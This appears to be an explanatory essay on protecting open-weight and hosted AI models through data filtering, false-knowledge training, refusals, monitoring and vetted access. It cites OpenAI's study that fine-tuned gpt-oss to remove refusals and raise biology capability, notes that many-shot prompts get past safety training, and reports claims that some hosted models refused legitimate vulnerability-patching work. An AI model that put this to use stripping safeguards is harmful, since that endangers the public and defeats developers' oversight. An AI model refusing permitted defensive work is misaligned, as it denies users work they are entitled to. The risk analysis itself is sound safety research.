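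A developer who removes only the most dangerous documents leaves these premises in place. This may be why narrow filters have worked poorly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering can give durable protection, but filtering out niche scientific topics does not. They also cite an ineffective filter that OpenAI researchers applied to the open-weight model gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from the harmless documents that a filter lets through.

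Filtering out a whole field removes more harmless knowledge, and the published tests may underestimate the loss. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general knowledge, but they left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Their results therefore don't show how much the model lost in the subjects closest to the filter's target, which a vaccine researcher would need.

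### Replacing knowledge with falsehoods

A developer who has to keep the premises could try corrupting the dangerous knowledge instead, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no convincing gain over filtering alone when they trained filtered models on false biology. Scores on the biology test often rose. For the training data, they had Claude write two false versions of the WMDP forget set. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology.

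At best, the models seemed to relearn the real material slightly more slowly under a fine-tuning attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the effect was weak partly because Claude altered each document separately, so the errors didn't add up to a coherent set of false beliefs. An earlier experiment at Anthropic changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so a consistent false account may still work. However, it wouldn't stop a user from giving the model the correct paper.

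### Skills and dispositions

Dangerous cybersecurity ability is harder to separate from harmless ability than dangerous virology is, because much of it is a skill. A software vulnerability is usually an ordinary programming mistake, so a model that learns to find and fix mistakes also learns where programs fail. It can test its guesses by running code, often in seconds. Dangerous virology depends more on measurements from specialised papers, which a classifier can recognise, and checking a guess in a laboratory can take days.

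Moonshot's attempt shows the difficulty. The company removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning, while trying to keep its general coding ability. AsiaOne reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the filtered model still solved about nine tenths as many problems and beat its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak".

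Advanced hacking skill may be separable from programming skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes an earlier Moonshot model that did well on general benchmarks but badly at exploiting vulnerabilities, possibly because Moonshot trained it largely on outputs from Claude, whose safety classifiers block advanced hacking requests. If so, advanced hacking skill doesn't come automatically with good programming. This explanation is unconfirmed, though, and a comparison between different companies' models is weaker evidence than Moonshot's comparison of two versions of the same model. O'Brien expects the two skills to be difficult to separate, but he had expected the same of biology.

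Filtering is less effective against harms that depend on a model's disposition, such as writing abuse, partly because a user can show the model what to do. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on text filtered for toxicity, and found that prompts with a series of harmful examples could still get past the models' safety training. The group that made the models had speculated that a model must understand harmful behaviour in order to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for dispositions but not for precise technical knowledge. On their view, a developer should filter out the technical knowledge but let the model learn what abuse and fraud look like, and train it not to engage in them.

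## Why the choice depends on who holds the weights

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI applied different standards to two of its models. It treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, meaning the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It offered the model anyway, but only through its own service. It released the weights of gpt-oss only after concluding that the model would stay below High even if an attacker fine-tuned it. A company can serve a High model if it trusts the refusals, classifiers and monitoring around it. Once it publishes the weights, other people decide whether to keep those safeguards, and, as the University of Oxford (2025) notes, nobody can recall the model.

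### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models often report how frequently their models refuse unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, before its release, with what they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

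Wallace and colleagues first removed gpt-oss's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell close to zero, and the model kept its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions, including those in WMDP, and taught it to search the web while it reasoned. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

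One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 that didn't refuse on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

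Fine-tuning on 264 hacking exercises achieved much less. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web searches rarely helped, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up early or mishandling tools. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for reassurance. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR judged that the published study at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

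The second ground is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open-weight models to High.

Marginal risk matters for filtering too. If attackers can download an equally capable unfiltered model, they can use that instead. Filtering an open-weight model therefore prevents the most harm when the model is more capable than the unfiltered models available, and the benefit shrinks as that gap narrows.

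### What OpenAI left out of the training data

OpenAI says that it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters from GPT-4o, a hosted model, so it already considered such filtering worthwhile even when it kept the weights. OpenAI does not say how much text the filters removed or how many hazardous documents they missed. For GPT-5, another hosted model, it describes its data filtering more generally, as a way to reduce personal information and help keep out harmful or sensitive content.

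OpenAI also cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model that performs about as well on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two also performed about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains in safety and that, for the same reason, an attacker might gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology.

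That second inference is doubtful for the documents that the filters removed entirely. Half of a large dataset still describes most common facts many times, so adding the other half may teach the model little, but restoring the only documents that describe a rare procedure could teach it something new. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might have raised the model's capability further, but they didn't try it. Their worst-case study therefore omits the attack that would best test the filter. Their fine-tuned model could also search the web, which may have supplied some of what the filter had kept out.

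### Biological models without viral data

Refusal is poorly suited to protein and DNA models, because users supply a sequence instead of a question and may give no sign of its purpose.

The protein model ESM3-open and the DNA model Evo 2 rely mainly on filtering instead. ESM3-open's developers removed viral proteins from its training data and tried to prevent it from following prompts about viruses and toxins. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The filtering made both models, as released, worse at tasks involving the excluded viruses.

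How long the effect of filtering lasts depends on the user. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announces the release of Evo 2's weights, training data and training code. Researchers can therefore check what the model learned from, but an attacker can also use the developers' code to train it on viral genomes, many of which are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing such a filter would cost under $80 for a protein model with 3 billion parameters. The larger Evo 2 model has 40 billion and reads DNA, so the estimate doesn't apply directly, but computing costs are unlikely to stop a well-funded group. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) also treats filtering alone as a weak safeguard for open-weight biological models.

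### What developers say about newer open-weight models

The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026. Mistral emphasises refusal as the model's safeguard. Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 per cent of harmful cybersecurity prompts across three public test sets, the highest rate among the open models Mistral compared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51 per cent. The opening sections of Mistral's announcement, which cover coding, cybersecurity and these refusals, do not mention data filtering or unlearning.

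Fine-tuning could probably remove most of these refusals and give access to the model's considerable knowledge and skill. The preview version of Large 4 solved 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from security competitions.

Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo in December 2026. Its announcement opens with demonstrations, such as a complete chess game that Ergo programmed from a single prompt, and does not mention filtering, unlearning or refusal in that part. Launch posts are mainly advertisements, so the omission is poor evidence about how Amazon trained the model. In its safety framework, Amazon promises to apply appropriate safeguards when evaluations show that a frontier model has crossed a critical threshold, such as the ability to guide someone in developing chemical or biological weapons.

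Moonshot was more explicit about removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but such disclosures seem uncommon. In a discussion on O'Brien's LessWrong page, one participant who had seen little about filtering from developers of open models asked which companies treat it as a robust solution.

### Safeguards that need a server

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on Apple desktop computers. Someone running it at home can try prompts as often as they like without anyone else seeing them. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen each prompt and reply, look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and close accounts. When it learns of a new attack, it can update its safeguards for every user at once.

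*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that external reviewers agreed the model was safe to release with refusal training, content filters and continuous monitoring. That conclusion applies to the model with its safeguards, so it wouldn't justify publishing the weights.

Account bans matter because attackers rely on repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a probability s of producing a harmful answer, and each unsuccessful attempt has a probability d of getting the account banned. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success before a ban is

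P = s / (s + (1 − s)d).

With s at 0.1 per cent and d at 5 per cent, P is about 2 per cent. Without bans, 1,000 attempts at the same success rate would give the attacker a 63 per cent chance. An attacker who could open 50 accounts would again have a chance of about 63 per cent, so bans help only if new accounts are hard to get, for example because the company checks its customers' identities.

These numbers are invented, and real attackers learn from their failures. They can also test an attack on an open-weight model before trying it on a hosted one. Safeguards on hosted models don't always work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) mentions that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A company that keeps records of conversations can at least investigate such a case and block the users,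 while the developer of a downloaded model may never learn that it happened.

For a hosted model, non-use can be an adequate aim even though the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Refusals don't have to withstand fine-tuning if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, and they can miss some harmful prompts if other safeguards catch most of those. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm one answer that gets through could do.

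### Stolen weights and customised models

Theft removes most of these protections. The classifiers, records and account controls run separately from the model, so they don't restrict a thief who copies only the weights. The thief can also fine-tune away refusals and circuit breaking. A stolen hosted model could be more dangerous than any model the company would have chosen to publish. OpenAI, for instance, was willing to serve a model it treated as High, but one reason it gave for releasing gpt-oss's weights was that the model did not reach that level.

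Of the three approaches, only absence would still hinder someone who stole the weights, because they would have to get the missing knowledge elsewhere. The value of this protection depends on how likely theft is and how easily the thief could find suitable training text. A company could instead spend the money on better security, but that would not help once a model had leaked.

Offering fine-tuning as a service is less drastic than releasing the weights, because the company keeps them and can inspect the customer's data, screen the model's replies after training and refuse to serve the model. Mistral, for example, offers customers the same training and customisation environment that it used for Large 4. Inspecting the data works poorly if the dangerous knowledge is merely hidden, because harmless texts such as encyclopaedia articles may be enough to bring it back, and a reviewer would have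 no reason to reject them. Wallace and colleagues also point out that training for legitimate purposes, such as general science or cybersecurity, can increase dangerous capabilities as a by-product.

If the knowledge is absent, a customer who wants to add it by fine-tuning has to upload text that teaches it or lets the model infer it. A reviewer or classifier is more likely to recognise that text. Filtering the original training data therefore makes later fine-tuning easier to police, an advantage that tests of the filtered model alone don't measure.

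### Access for vetted users

Before releasing Large 4's weights, Mistral gave cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities access to the same model with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. A company can make exceptions like this for individual customers, as long as the model retains the relevant knowledge.

Mistral argues that a provider's restrictions can also harm defenders. Security staff often have to reproduce a flaw before they can repair it, and losing access to a model during an attack could make the damage worse. On one test that requires both reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, Mistral's Large 4 preview scored 82 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused, not because they lacked the skill. Mistral was advertising its own model, so its choice of test deserves some caution, but the task is legitimate.

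Absence would be worse for these defenders, because no exception could restore the missing knowledge. A vaccine laboratory that needs detailed virology would have to supply the missing papers or use another model. Anthropic explains that a company using filtering would have to train two models to offer versions with and without advanced virology, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive at the frontier. GRAM could produce both versions from one training run, but Anthropic doesn't use it in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

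### Is absence worth its cost in a hosted model?

Anthropic nevertheless considers controlling what a model knows potentially more robust than refusals and classifiers, even for models it hosts. A successful jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past the safeguards, gives the attacker access to whatever knowledge the model has. Stricter safeguards reduce that risk but tend to block more harmless requests. If a model lacks the most dangerous knowledge, its developer may be able to use more permissive classifiers, so biologists doing ordinary work might meet fewer refusals.

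Many uses don't require broad knowledge. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, quoted on O'Brien's page, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why models intended for specific public-sector tasks had to be trained on everything. A model that processes benefit claims could lack knowledge of advanced virology with little effect on its users. The objection about legitimate users is much stronger for a general-purpose model that research laboratories also rely on.

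How much legitimate users lose also depends on how much the developer removes. Few would miss detailed instructions for making weapons, but the broad filters that Casper and colleagues consider durable remove knowledge that far more researchers need. For a hosted model used in science, refusals with exceptions for vetted users are therefore more practical for most dual-use knowledge, as long as the company can keep the weights secure.
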